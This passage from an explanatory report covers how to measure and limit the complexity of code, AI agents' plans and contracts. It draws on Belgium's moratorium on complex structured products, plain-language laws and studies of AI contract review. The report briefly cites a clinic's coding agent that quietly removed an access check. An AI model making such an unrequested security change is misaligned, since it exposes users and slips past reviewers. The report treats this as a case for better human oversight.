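Patel and colleagues then looked at 405 cases in which only one of the two attempts succeeded. Differences in cyclomatic and cognitive complexity didn't explain which attempt succeeded, but changes in how the code checked its input or handled errors did. When the model had made such a change, the odds that only the attempt on human-written code succeeded were 1.83 times as high. The readers in this study were AI agents, and people might have trouble with different things. Still, the clinic's agent made a similar kind of change when it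 removed the check, and that change was small and had little effect on any complexity count.

Automatic measures are more reliable for comparing pieces of code than for judging them singly. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, trained models to predict how people would judge single pieces of code, and the models rarely beat simple guessing rules. When predicting which of two pieces people on average found easier, the models beat those rules in 96.8% of the set-ups. Such measures are therefore better suited to a rule that makes a producer prepare two versions and hand over the clearer one than to a fixed ceiling, which requires judging each artifact alone.

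### Counting what a reader must look up

A count of outside items can reveal a problem that readability scores and page limits miss. Both versions of the renewal clause refer the owner to Schedule 4, so both score 1, even though their Flesch scores differ by 70 points. The count would also flag the three one-page agreements that together trap the bakery, because the lease ends only when the other two have ended.

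Software engineers have a comparable measure, Response for Class, which roughly counts the routines a section of code can set off, including routines outside that section. It correlated at 0.79 with cyclomatic complexity across 862,517 sections of Java code, according to *Evaluating the Dependency Between Cyclomatic Complexity and Response For Class* (2024). Response for Class may therefore also partly reflect size.

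The idea seems largely untested for contracts. It would be easy to try, since a program can list defined terms, schedules and links. But the program would have to treat them differently, because reading a definition on the same page takes a few seconds, while following a link to a separate policy might take an hour.

### Why plans are harder

Code metrics work because a programming language has fixed rules, so a tool can draw the graph without understanding what the program is for. An AI agent's plan, however, is usually in ordinary language. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* points out that the standard code metrics can't capture the logic of the written instructions inside AI software. A readability formula could score a plan, but the charity's 140 steps might all be short, clear sentences and still be in a dangerous order.

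Four counts could serve as rough stand-ins until someone tests them against readers:

- **Steps.** The charity's plan has 140. This is easy to count, but it depends on how finely the agent divides the work.
- **Branches.** These are points where the next step depends on a result. France's financial regulator uses a similar count for investment products, as Hess and Kanzari, in *Derivatives and structured products’ complexity, current practices, industry habits and, regulatory attempts*, describe.
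- **Irreversible actions.** Suppose the plan has three: deleting the old database, closing the old supplier's account and emailing every donor.
- **Unstated assumptions.** Step 96, for example, relies on the new copy being complete.

A low count isn't always good. The charity's plan would be safer with one more branch, "if the copy is incomplete, stop", but a strict cap on branches would discourage adding it.

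The number of irreversible actions measures what is at stake more than how hard the plan is to follow, and Hess and Kanzari warn against confusing risk with complexity. But it may be the most useful of the four counts for an office manager with 20 minutes, because it narrows 140 steps to the three that deserve a close look.

Unstated assumptions are the hardest to count because a person has to notice them first. A rule could require the agent to list what must be true before each irreversible action and name the earlier step that confirms it. In the charity's plan, the entry for step 96 would read "the new copy is complete" but name no earlier step that confirms this. A program could count the unconfirmed assumptions on the list, but it would miss any that the agent left off.

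### Testing readers directly

All these measures are proxies for whether a reader will find what matters. The alternative is a planted-error test, which measures this directly.

Asking people whether they understood something is not a reliable way to tell whether they did. In 440 judgments from the Scalabrino experiment, which De Silva and colleagues reanalysed, readers said they understood the code 69.1% of the time but answered all three questions about it correctly only 17.5% of the time.

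For the bakery's lease, the test could run like this:

1. A lawyer lists harmful terms that have caused real disputes, such as hidden renewals, and writes five of them into copies of the lease. Other copies stay clean, to measure false alarms.
2. The tester recruits small-business owners who have never seen the lease and assigns the copies at random.
3. Each owner gets an hour and a small payment for every harmful term found, with a deduction for false alarms.
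4. Two graders who don't know which copy an owner had score the answers.
5. The tester publishes the share of planted terms found, the rate of false alarms and the margin of error.

Any questions in the test should be about what the artifact does. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) had five senior engineers rank eight pieces of code by difficulty, then gave the same code to 44 students. The time students took to work out a program's output correlated at 0.86 with the engineers' ranking. Questions about the code's form, such as whether a certain name appears in a condition, correlated negatively with the ranking. For the lease, "What would you owe if you left next March?" is probably a better question than "Which page mentions renewal?"

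The number of readers a test needs depends on how close the result is to the standard. In the earlier example, 40 owners found 45% of the harmful terms. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points if every find is independent, but 9 points is more realistic because careful readers tend to find several terms and careless ones none. That is precise enough to conclude that the lease fails a standard of 80%. If owners found 85% of the harmful terms in another lease, the tester would need about 70 readers to be confident that it passed.

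The 40-person test would cost about $8,000 at invented but plausible rates: $2,400 to pay the owners, $1,600 to recruit them, $3,000 for ten hours of a lawyer's time and $1,000 for grading. That is 80 cents per customer if 10,000 customers sign the same lease. If an AI system writes a new lease for every customer, the company can test only a sample, and the result holds only if later leases resemble those in the sample.

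The same test isn't worth running on a single pull request, because it would cost far more than writing the code. The clinic could instead plant an error in an occasional pull request, record whether its developer catches it, and remove it before the change goes live. After 20 planted errors, the margin of error on the catch rate would still be about 22 percentage points, so this method would reveal a serious problem but not a small decline.

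The result can depend on who the readers are. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* reports that 105 US attorneys read contract excerpts in legal and plain English. They did better than laypeople overall, but they also understood the plain versions better than the legal ones. A leasing company that tested its contract on attorneys would overestimate how well its customers understand it, so the rule has to require readers who resemble those customers. The results of Arvan and colleagues suggest that students may be an acceptable substitute for engineers in ranking code, but even if both groups rank it the same way, they might not find the same share of errors.

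Averages can also hide poor results among the people who most need protection. A lease would just meet the 80% standard if experienced owners found 95% of the harmful terms and an equal number of new owners found 65%. In Davis's experiment, young, poor, African-American and inexperienced consumers gained the most from the redrafted contract, so a test should report results by group. It could also include a group of owners who use an AI assistant, to show how much the detection rate depends on having one.

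A regulator could use this test to set the threshold for a simple count, such as a page limit. It could test leases of 5, 10, 20 and 40 pages, find the length at which the detection rate drops below 80%, and set the limit there. The limit would then be based on evidence about readers, though someone would have to run the test again when drafting habits changed.

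## Limits on complex financial products

Almost every bank and insurer in Belgium has promised not to sell the general public an investment whose payout formula contains more than three mechanisms. The promise took effect in August 2011 and covers structured products, the formula-based investments that had been growing more complex across Europe for years. It is probably the closest thing yet to a limit on complexity, and there are public figures on how many products it has kept off the market.

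### How the Belgian moratorium works

In 2010, Belgians held about €85 billion in structured products, compared with €200 billion in regulated savings accounts. A law passed that July allowed the country's Financial Services and Markets Authority (FSMA) to ban or restrict products sold to retail investors, who are mostly private individuals. The FSMA began with a milder step. Its *Moratorium on the distribution of particularly complex structured products* (2011) asked sellers to hold back such products while it consulted on a binding rule. By 29 July 2011, according to the FSMA, all the representative banks and insurers had signed. The consultation closed that October, but the FSMA (2026) still describes the moratorium as setting the criteria for which structured products are too complex to sell.

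The only penalty in the text for breaking the promise is that a firm may lose its place on a public list of signatories. Firms presumably signed because the regulator could already impose something stricter.

A signatory's promise applies to a structured product in any legal form, whether it is a fund, a note, an insurance contract or a deposit. It normally binds every sales channel in the same group too, so a bank gains nothing by repackaging a forbidden formula as an insurance policy. A product counts as particularly complex if it fails any of four criteria:

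- **Accessible underlying.** The underlying is whatever the payout depends on, and an ordinary investor must be able to follow it online or in the press. Well-known share indices, interest rates and inflation qualify. Hedge funds and most commodities don't. If the bank picks its own set of shares, it must include at least 16.
- **A strategy that is not overly complex.** The FSMA rules out four designs: a temporary fixed return used as bait, exposure to losses without an equal share in gains, a payout that jumps after a tiny market move, and "capital protection" that depends on a condition.
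- **No more than three mechanisms in the formula.**
- **Transparency.** The seller must disclose all costs in its marketing material and publish the product's market value at least every three months. The product can't carry the seller's name if another firm issued it.

A mechanism is any step that calculates something from the performance of the underlying. Suppose a product returns the investor's capital after five years plus 120% of any rise in a share index, up to a maximum gain of 40%. The multiplier and the cap count as two mechanisms. The bank could add a third and stay within the limit, such as a memory coupon, which pays out missed interest later if the market recovers. If it then tied the payout to the best performer among several indices, the product would have four mechanisms and exceed the limit.

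The guaranteed return of capital doesn't count toward the limit, because the FSMA exempts mechanisms it considers good for the client. FSMA's *Technical questions relating to the provisions of the moratorium* (2011) lists four kinds: a guaranteed minimum payment, a feature that locks in gains already made, an average of several market readings instead of a single one, and a formula that pays the same for a fall as for an equal rise. Without these exemptions, a bank could get a product under the limit by removing the investor's protection. A cap on branches in the charity's migration plan would need a similar exemption for steps like "if the copy is incomplete, stop".

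### The rule against sudden jumps

The ban on jumps means that a marginal change in the underlying must not alter what the investor receives by more than 10% of the product's nominal value. The FSMA illustrates this with a five-year product that protects the investor's capital and pays 5% a year, or only 1% if the underlying has fallen below its starting value.

An investor who puts in €10,000 earns €500 a year, or €2,500 in total, if the index stays slightly above its starting value. If it stays slightly below, the investor earns €100 a year, or €500 in total. The €2,000 difference is 20% of the investment, twice the limit. With the lower rate at 1%, the higher rate could be at most 3%, or a little more if the bank discounts later payments to their present value, as the FSMA allows.

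This product fits into one sentence and can't lose the investor's capital, so it would pass a page limit or a readability test. The rule would also stop Fixeo, one of the European products described earlier. The investor got everything back if the index ended at 60.1% of its starting level, but lost 40% of the money if it ended at 59.9%. The American note in Vokata's paired example would fail as well. It advertised 18% and dropped its protection if the share had one bad enough day.

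The finance model by Arora and colleagues supports this kind of rule, because a seller gains little from pushing a product just over its limit if crossing it has only a small effect.

The bakery's oven lease has the same kind of jump. The owner owes nothing more if she gives notice on the last day of the ten-day window, but three more years of payments if she gives it a day later. A regulator could forbid any contract in which a day's delay costs the customer more than 10% of the original price. A program could help enforce this by comparing what the customer owes under slightly different dates. This rule may be a more promising model for AI-written contracts than counting mechanisms, because it targets a harmful pattern that doesn't depend on length. But it wouldn't catch the clinic's coding agent deleting the access check, because the code doesn't pay out a sum to compare.

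### Checks before sale, and an exit for the wealthy

Before a product goes on sale, signatories send the FSMA their marketing material and the separate values of the product's savings and derivative parts. The regulator answers within five working days of receiving a complete file. Firms can also discuss a design informally beforehand.

The arrangement works partly because the volume is small. In the years with published figures, the FSMA closely examined between 16 and 50 products with new features. An AI system that drafts a different lease for each of 10,000 customers would overwhelm a process like this, unless the regulator approved a template and the leasing company could change only a few fields in it.

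The moratorium also has an opt-out. A seller may offer particularly complex products to clients who hold more than €500,000 with it, but only for the part of their money above that amount. If a client has €600,000 at a bank, the bank can market such products for €100,000. The documents must state clearly that the product counts as particularly complex under the moratorium. The seller decides whether to use the opt-out and must then apply it to all eligible clients, so an individual can't request an exception.

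Banks have used this opt-out heavily. It covered 3,224 (49%) of the 6,586 structured products that sellers distributed between August 2011 and the end of 2023, according to the FSMA's *Annual Report 2023* (2024). Nearly all of those 3,224 were private notes, which may each have raised little money, and the FSMA's totals leave out the sums invested in them.

The opt-out is an access test based on wealth, and the Brazilian study gave reason to doubt tests of that kind. Wealth makes a loss easier to bear but doesn't help anyone understand a formula. A rule for AI-written contracts that exempted large companies would rest on a similar assumption, that these companies can understand what they sign, although a large company can at least have its lawyers review the contract.

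### What the FSMA turned away

For several years, the FSMA reported how many products with new features it had analysed and how many had failed. The earliest figure in the table comes from *Belgium's watchdog banned 46 products in 2014 under moratorium*, an article by SRP, a trade news service for structured products. Most of the later figures also come from SRP articles.

| Year | Products examined | Blocked | Share blocked |
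|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | 46 | – |
| 2017 | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 2018 | 39 | 16 | 41% |
| 2019 | 35 | 10 | 29% |
| 2020 | 38 | 12 | 32% |
| 2021 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 2022 | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| 2023 | – | 0 | – |

Sources disagree on how many products the FSMA blocked in 2018. Its report for that year and SRP's *Belgian watchdog blocked 16 products in 2018* both give 16. A later SRP article, about 2019, gives the 2018 figure as 20, which SRP had reported for 2017.

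The FSMA blocked 113 products in these eight years alone, so the moratorium clearly had some effect. The fall from 46 to none is harder to interpret, since much of it came from having fewer new designs to examine. The share that failed dropped less, from 40% in 2017 and 2018 to 28% over the next four years, and with so few products that drop could be due to chance.

One possible reason is that the market shrank. According to the FSMA's figures, sellers issued €62 billion of products to the general public from August 2011 to the end of 2023, or about €5 billion a year. Belgians held €85 billion in 2010, and sustaining that amount would take roughly €11 billion to €17 billion of new products a year if products last five to eight years, as most did in 2025.

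Between 2021 and 2023, the number of products offered to the general public fell from 144 to 61, while the amount invested in them rose from €1.4 billion to €3.8 billion. The average investment per product rose from about €10 million to €62 million. Total investment then fell to just over €2 billion in 2024, according to FSMA's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), and recovered to nearly €3 billion in 2025. Fewer refusals after 2021 therefore partly reflect a smaller range of products, though investors were still buying them.

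Interest rates probably explain part of the simplification too. A bank that promises to return €100 in five years has to set aside about €82 when rates are 4%, which leaves €18 for a derivative that could raise the return. At 0.5% it has to set aside about €98, and the remaining €2 buys very little unless the bank attaches conditions. When rates rose in 2022, banks could afford to offer simple products with guaranteed capital again. SRP's *Belgium 9M 2022 FSMA says no to house indices* describes a shift that year from products tied to single share indices to products linked to interest rates. In 2023 and 2024, more than 98% of the money went into products that guaranteed all or nearly all of the capital. By 2025 the share with a full guarantee was down to 88%, and baskets of shares were again the most common underlying asset by value.

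Banks also adapted. A firm that knows the criteria and can talk to the regulator in advance has little reason to submit a product that will fail. SRP's *FSMA bans 12 structured products, detects KID shortcomings* reports that many of the products that still failed in 2020 were tied to house indices, which a bank designs for its own products. SRP's *FSMA bans five products, targets crypto investments* reports the same for all five products blocked in 2022. The FSMA tightened its rules on complex indices in October 2023. SRP reports that the FSMA blocked no products that year because the products were less complex than before.

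The FSMA credits the moratorium with simplifying the market. It also notes that Belgium's financial ombudsman, in its report for 2018, named the moratorium as one reason for a drop in investment complaints. Fewer complaints are better evidence than fewer refusals because complaints come from customers. But the ombudsman also credited EU rules on how firms treat clients, and falling sales would reduce complaints in any case.

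A comparison with similar countries that had no such limit would help, but the study of 55,000 products ends in 2010, before the moratorium began. France isn't a clean comparison because its securities regulator, the AMF (2010), has its own rule, which also uses a decision tree and a count of mechanisms. A market survey by the Pôle commun ACPR-AMF, a joint unit of France's financial regulators, found that products sold there complied with the rule, and that most of those without capital protection had low to moderate complexity. The share of more sophisticated designs still rose slightly in 2023, so a market can become more complex while staying within a limit.

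The products do seem to have become simpler, but it is unclear how much the moratorium contributed. None of these figures measures whether Belgian buyers understand what they own. The FSMA could check this with a version of the planted-error test from the previous section, by showing buyers a product's documents and asking what they would receive if the index ended 10% lower.

### The industry's objections

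GlobalCapital's *Belgian Moratorium On Complex Structured Products* reports market observers' objection that the moratorium might make payouts more transparent but wouldn't remove market risk or the risk that the issuer goes bankrupt. The moratorium applies regardless of a product's risk, and the FSMA itself warns in the text that a product that passes isn't risk-free.

Read literally, the criteria can treat a riskier product as less complex. A product tied to a single listed share has an accessible underlying, but one tied to ten shares selected by the bank does not, because a bank-selected basket must contain at least 16. The moratorium does not cover ordinary shares, so a customer can put all her savings into one company.

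This justifies separate rules on risk, but it is a weak reason to allow confusing products. The more practical danger is that customers will mistake approval for safety. The FSMA anticipated this. Signatories may mention the moratorium in their marketing, but the wording the FSMA gives them includes a statement that this implies no judgement about risk. A lease that passed a complexity limit would need a similar statement, because a short contract can still be unfair.

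Firms also expected to sell less. In *Belgium's moratorium on retail structured products dissected*, Amaury Des Deserts of the French bank BNP Paribas predicted that volumes would fall and distributors would hesitate. Private banks worried less because of the opt-out. According to the same article, the FSMA changed its original term, "needlessly complex", to "particularly complex" after the industry took offence at the stigma.

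The moratorium disadvantages customers who understand a forbidden product and want it. Someone might understand the five-year example, expect the index to rise and prefer a chance of earning 5% to a certain 3%. If that person has less than €500,000 at the bank, they can't buy the product from a signatory, even if they ask for it. The FSMA argues that simpler products are easier to compare, which helps customers see their choices and makes sellers compete. That is plausible for most buyers, but the moratorium gives people below the €500,000 threshold no way to prove that they understand a product.

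GlobalCapital's *SFOA* reports that panellists at a Swiss industry meeting said the moratorium had harmed competition and created an uneven playing field. The FSMA argues the opposite, because the same criteria apply to banking and insurance products. Both can be right, because the moratorium removes the advantage of choosing one legal form over another but exempts portfolios managed for a client and products bought on an exchange without any sales effort by the seller. A limit on AI-written contracts would create similar boundaries, for example between a lease and a rental subscription that serves the same purpose.

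### Testing the buyer, or warning them

EU law instead requires an appropriateness test. Before selling a complex investment without giving advice, a firm must ask whether the client has enough knowledge and experience to understand the risks. If the client seems to lack the necessary experience, the firm must warn them but may still carry out the order. Febelfin, the Belgian banking federation, tells customers that the EU rules didn't replace the moratorium, so Belgian banks must follow both.

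The test covers experience, so it fits the Brazilian evidence better than a wealth threshold does, but firms may also ask about education, which was no better a guide than wealth. The test is much weaker than one that controls access, because an unsuitable buyer can ignore the warning. The firm that runs it also earns money from the sale, as if the leasing company decided whether the bakery's owner could understand its lease.

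The FSMA has some evidence on how sellers carry out checks of this kind. In 2024, it arranged 114 visits to insurance companies and intermediaries by mystery shoppers posing as customers interested in savings or investment insurance. In several cases, the seller didn't gather enough information about the customer's knowledge and experience. Sales software can block a transaction when answers are missing, but some advisers worked on paper, and others gave advice before completing the software's steps, so its alerts came too late. In 2025, the FSMA carried out announced inspections of a number of brokers and found broadly the same problems.

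These visits concerned insurance and involved advice, so they don't measure how often banks skip the appropriateness test. But they suggest that an access test fails easily when it depends on a salesperson to stop a sale. A clinic that lets only qualified developers approve complex code could avoid part of this problem by having its software block anyone from merging a change until an approved reviewer has signed it.

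Since 2018, the EU has also required sellers of packaged investments to give retail customers a key information document of no more than three pages. If the product counts as complex, the document must include a comprehension alert warning that the product "is not simple and may be difficult to understand".

An alert costs almost nothing and leaves every product on the market. But because the wording is the same for every complex product, a customer can't learn from it which condition to worry about. For the FSMA's five-year example, "you could earn €2,000 less if the index ends slightly lower" would be far more useful. The bakery's owner would likewise learn more from a first-page notice of the renewal date than from a statement that her lease is complicated.

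The mystery shoppers also found that customers didn't always receive the key information document, so some may not have seen its warning. This doesn't show whether people who read the warning change their minds. Vokata found that demand follows the advertised rate, which is a reason to expect little effect from a general warning when the rate still appears beside it.

EU institutions have since turned to product costs. At the end of 2025, they reached a political agreement on the Retail Investment Strategy, a package of changes to investor protection, according to AMAFI, a French association of financial firms. One of the package's main aims is value for money. Pôle commun ACPR-AMF's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) says French regulators will continue their discussions on the strategy in 2026. It is too early to measure the package's effect on the appropriateness test or the comprehension alert.

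Belgium's financial regulator, the FSMA, already checks whether insurance offers value for money by asking insurers with the most expensive products to justify what they charge. In 2025, it completed 165 reviews of investment options inside life insurance policies. Insurers cut the costs of 98 options and withdrew 38, and the FSMA found 14 satisfactory as they were. The other 15 were the responsibility of regulators in other countries. Because the FSMA chose expensive products, these figures are weak evidence about the whole market, but the reviews led insurers to change or withdraw most of the options without customers having to understand them.

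A regulator could treat the bakery's lease the same way and ask the leasing company to justify a three-year automatic renewal. An official would then have to read one template closely, which is more realistic than expecting 10,000 owners to do so.

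## Plain-language rules and AI-drafted contracts

Plain-language laws mostly regulate how a contract is worded, not what its terms are. Under such a law, the leasing company could keep its three-year renewal but would have to explain it in words the bakery's owner understands. Lawmakers have tried several versions, and researchers have measured the effects of some of them.

### What the laws require

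Since October 1998, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required plain English in parts of every prospectus, the document a company publishes when it sells shares or bonds to the public. Rule 421(d), in the text published by the SEC (2014), applies to the cover pages, the summary and the section on risks. It requires short sentences, concrete everyday words, the active voice, and tables or bullet lists for complex material where possible, and it bans legal jargon and multiple negatives. Companies need only comply "substantially", and there is no minimum score. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, checked the text in August 2026 and showed no amendment since 2011.

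SEC staff enforce the rule by commenting on companies' filings. FindLaw's *Plain English Comes to M & A Disclosure*, a guide for lawyers written when the rule was new, suggests that securities lawyers would probably never have taken the rule seriously without those comments.

Congress set weaker requirements for the government's own writing. The *Plain Writing Act of 2010* requires federal agencies to write clearly when they explain benefits, taxes or how to comply with the law. Agencies must train staff and report on their progress every year. But the Act exempts regulations, rules out judicial review and gives citizens no enforceable right. Congress's official copy, dated September 2019, records no amendments.

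Many US states set a minimum reading score for insurance policies. *Requirements for the use of readable and understandable insurance policies* (New York State Senate, 2014) sets New York's minimum at 45 on the Flesch scale. An officer of the insurer certifies the score, and the state's insurance superintendent may accept a lower one. The score excludes medical terms, wording that other laws require and any word the policy itself defines, though these are often the hardest parts to read.

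NAIC's *Readability Requirements* (2025), a state-by-state chart from the association of US insurance regulators, shows how much the minimum readability score varies. Arizona sets it at 40 for car and home policies, Florida at 45 and Colorado at 50 for car and health policies, while Alabama, Idaho and Illinois have no such provision. All these minimums are below 60, the usual mark for plain English. Insurance Journal (2019) objects more fundamentally that these laws don't address what the policies cover. A policy could exclude almost every kind of damage and still pass if its sentences were short and clear.

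EU law gives the drafter of a consumer contract a financial reason to be clear. Article 5 of *Council Directive 93/13/EEC on unfair terms in consumer contracts* (Council of the European Communities, 1993) requires written terms to be in plain, intelligible language. If the meaning of a term is in doubt, the reading most favourable to the consumer prevails. The directive is still in force, and the current consolidated text on EUR-Lex dates from May 2022.

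Suppose a gym contract requires "one month's notice" and a member cancels on 15 March. The gym says the month starts on 1 April, and the member says it starts at once. If both readings are plausible, the member's reading applies and the member stops paying on 15 April, which gives the gym a reason to write the next contract more carefully. The rule doesn't apply when a consumer group or other body asks a court to stop a company from using a term, because interpreting a bad term generously could allow the company to keep using it.

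Article 5 would not help the bakery's owner, because she is leasing the oven for her business and so isn't a consumer. Even if she were, the renewal clause is clear to anyone who reads as far as page 31, so there would be no doubt to resolve in her favour. She would then have to rely on the separate duty to use plain, intelligible language. Lawyers still disagree about the effect of breaching that duty. The term might count as unfair and so not bind the consumer, or it might never have become part of the contract.

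The UK's rule for financial firms is the clearest existing example of a comprehension duty. The Financial Conduct Authority's *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty*, last updated in June 2026, requires firms to send customers communications they are likely to understand. Where appropriate, a firm must test a communication before using it, monitor its effect and fix any problems. If better wording wouldn't be enough, the firm may have to change the product or how it sells it. For example, if a leasing company under this duty found that customers kept missing the renewal clause however it was worded, the company would have to send a reminder or drop the clause.

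### What the laws achieved

The best evidence comes from the SEC's plain English rule. *Regulation and financial disclosure* (Loughran and McDonald, 2014) analysed prospectuses and annual reports filed between 1994 and 2009 and found that the rule substantially changed how companies wrote. The SEC only encouraged plain English in annual reports, but after 1998 companies were more likely to improve the style of these reports before issuing shares. Companies with better governance were more likely to comply.

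The improvement didn't last. McClane's *Regulating Substance Through Form* (2018) studied 2,255 prospectuses from companies going public. A program scored each one on how often it followed or broke the SEC's style rules. It also measured how much each prospectus overlapped with others from the same industry in the previous year, as a sign of copied text. Before the rule took effect in October 1998, scores were falling and copying was rising. Both trends then reversed sharply, but copying began to rise again in 2003. McClane suggests that new disclosure laws may have made cautious lawyers reuse wording that had already worked.

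The average prospectus grew from just under 40,000 words in 1996 to just over 100,000 in 2010. Reading time at 250 words a minute rose from under three hours to almost seven. The rule required short sentences but didn't limit how many a company could write.

Investors may still have benefited. Companies that broke more of the style rules tended to sell their shares further below what the market would have paid, often a sign that investors are unsure about a company. Better overall plain-English scores were associated with smaller discounts, but that result wasn't statistically significant. Compliance didn't noticeably raise legal fees or delay the sale. These are correlations, and a company with something to hide may both write badly and make investors nervous.

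Length may affect readability more than style does. In *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, Loughran and McDonald show that the Fog Index treats ordinary business words such as "company" and "operations" as complex. The file size of an annual report was a better measure of readability. After larger reports, share prices swung more, analysts disagreed more and earnings were further from expectations. Loughran and McDonald conclude that the SEC should push companies to be concise, but they reject a simple page limit as unreasonable. They also don't expect file size to work for other kinds of documents, so the result may not apply to leases.

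US law generally holds consumers to online contracts whether or not they read them, and has no general requirement that the contracts be readable. Benoliel and Becher (2019), in *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, scored the sign-up contracts of 500 popular US websites and found them typically about as hard to read as academic journal articles. This is hard to reconcile with Arbel's finding that the median consumer agreement is about as readable as a daily news article, though the two studies used different samples and readability scores depend on the software used to calculate them. Neither study compares similar contracts written with and without a plain-language law in force, so they can't show how much such a law would help.

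Early results of the UK's duty to test are mixed. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026) reports the regulator's September 2025 survey of 38 firms. Some said they had tested their communications but had little evidence of it, and several treated sales figures or a lack of complaints as proof that customers understood. Neither can show that customers understood a hidden renewal clause, because customers who haven't noticed it still buy and don't complain.

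One firm did much better, testing new product communications on customers in vulnerable circumstances and redrafting them until people correctly recalled at least 80% of the key points. This is close to the planted-error test described earlier, except that the firm chooses the key points. A leasing company could reach 80% by asking only about the monthly price and the delivery date, so a regulator would have to make sure the questions covered the terms most likely to hurt the customer.

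Another, smaller firm tested its letters and website on three to five customers every fortnight. If a third of customers misunderstand something, a group of five has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. Such a small test is good at finding common problems but can't show that a document meets a standard. If only 60% of customers understood a term, all five would still get it right about 8% of the time.

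### What makes legal writing hard

In *Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) tested the defence, often made by lawyers, that contracts are worded in a difficult way because their ideas are difficult. They found that contracts had far more rare words, passive verbs and clauses placed in the middle of other clauses than nine other kinds of English. People understood and remembered contract excerpts better when they were written without these features, and the clauses in the middle of sentences impaired memory the most.

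An invented version of the renewal clause shows the problem: "This lease shall, unless the customer, having paid all sums then due, delivers notice within the window, renew for three years." The reader must remember "shall" for 14 words before reaching "renew". The same terms could read: "This lease renews for three years. The customer can stop the renewal by paying everything due and then delivering notice within the window." This version keeps the payment condition and the order of the two steps.

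The earlier result on 105 US attorneys comes from *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), by the same researchers. The attorneys also rated the plain versions as equally enforceable, better overall and more likely to be signed by a client. These were opinions about excerpts, and no court had to interpret the contracts. But the ratings make it hard to argue that lawyers write legalese because they prefer it.

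In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (2024), the same researchers asked people without legal training to write laws, and these people also put clauses in the middle of sentences. They used far fewer of these clauses when they wrote about the same material in other forms. People seem to do this because they think it is how a law should sound. AI models learn from human writing, so they may well have picked up the same habit, but a drafter can ask for a plain version.

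### Who reads a plain contract

The standard objection is that most people don't read contracts, however plain they are. McClane describes critics who make this argument about investors. It is even more convincing for a bakery owner who has an oven to install, since clear writing on page 31 doesn't help her if she stops reading at page 5.

But her accountant might also read the contract before she signs, and a judge will read it if she ends up in court. Clear wording saves the accountant time and leaves the judge less to interpret.

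A few careful readers can also protect everyone else. If 10,000 customers get the same lease and 1% read it closely, 100 people could find the renewal clause and warn others. If an AI system writes a different lease for each customer, those 100 people learn only about their own contracts. This is a reason to require standard terms for small customers even if every lease is well written.

McClane argues that software may eventually make the writing style of contracts irrelevant, because a program can condense any document into a form that people understand. Copied standard wording helps, since a program can easily spot where one contract differs from the others. On this view, lawmakers should worry less about how contracts are written and more about whether customers have good software.

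How good that software needs to be depends on what the reader would do without it. In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models and model settings on 102 real commercial contracts. They asked 41 kinds of question about each contract, including what happens when the first term ends. The models had to quote the relevant clause or reply that there was none.

GPT-4.1, one of the two best models in the test, found about 69% of the relevant clauses. This figure is inferred from its F1 score of 0.641, which combines the share of relevant clauses a model finds with how rarely it raises a false alarm, and from a second score that gives more weight to finding clauses. When a contract had nothing relevant, GPT-4.1 still quoted a clause about one time in five. The models did worse on clauses that were long or of an unusual type, which is a concern for anyone checking a contract for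 a new kind of trick.

The 69% is probably too pessimistic for the bakery's owner. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it included the whole passage that the human experts had marked, but half of the renewal clause would be enough to warn her. The models they tested also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and today's are much stronger. Running GPT-4.1 on the full test cost about $50, or 50 cents per contract. An imperfect check is worth that price, especially for someone who would otherwise read five pages.

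Summaries can also come from the other party to the contract. The FCA found that some small firms put plain summaries above long terms they couldn't change. One firm added a 100-word summary to its renewal letter, along with larger print and clearer next steps. Customers then understood their cancellation terms better, although it isn't clear which change helped. The leasing company could use an AI to produce a similar summary in seconds. But the company would have little reason to mention the renewal, while an owner using her own assistant can at least choose what to ask.

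### What changes when AI writes the draft

There is little direct evidence on whether AI has made contracts longer or plainer. In principle it could do either. An AI can rewrite 48 pages in plain English for almost nothing, so expense is no longer an excuse for not redrafting, but it can add ten pages of unlikely scenarios just as cheaply.

Models may write longer drafts because of how they approach the work. For *LawFlow*, Das, Le and colleagues (2025) recorded law students advising pretend clients who wanted to start a small business, and compared their work with that of language models. The students moved back and forth between tasks, revised their plans and skipped what didn't apply. The models tended to work straight through every branch of the task, even when only one was relevant. An oven lease drafted this way might include rules for customers with several sites, even though the bakery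 has only one. But the study compared the steps taken, not the length of the finished agreements, and newer models may be better at leaving things out.

It is also unclear how many errors lawyers catch when they review an AI's draft. The lawyers and students in the study by Das and colleagues preferred to use AI to suggest ideas and find blind spots, with a person in charge of the whole job, but that preference isn't evidence of how reliable a law firm's reviewers are. A firm could measure this by planting errors in AI drafts, as the clinic could with its pull requests.

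### Contracts written as code

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, that automatically makes payments or transfers property when certain conditions are met. The rule that courts read unclear terms in the consumer's favour does little good at first, because the program moves the money before a court can consider what the parties meant. Programmers also can't easily correct the code after its release. Flaws in such code cost users about $60 million in the DAO hack and about $300 million in the Parity wallet freeze.

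In *SmartEval*, Goel, Capponi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, write 9,000 smart contracts from descriptions in ordinary English. The same model then scored each contract out of 100, mainly on whether the code did everything the description required. Contracts averaged 87.2 when the description was simple, with up to three functions and two states (stages the agreement can be in, such as "active" or "in arrears"). They averaged 71.8 when the description had at least eight functions and five states. The share of contracts that compiled, meaning a computer could turn them into a working program, fell from 94.1% to 73.2% between the two groups.

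The most common fault in the lower-scoring contracts was missing logic, such as a duty or condition that was in the description but not in the code. The clinic's missing access check was one example, and a reader who sees only the finished code is unlikely to notice it.

The scores are less reliable than the sample size suggests. Goel and colleagues didn't run the contracts to see whether they worked correctly. Three doctoral students gave 30 of the contracts an average score of 81.88, close to the model's 81.54, but the model's average covers all 9,000 contracts. Two averages can also match even if the graders disagree about individual contracts.

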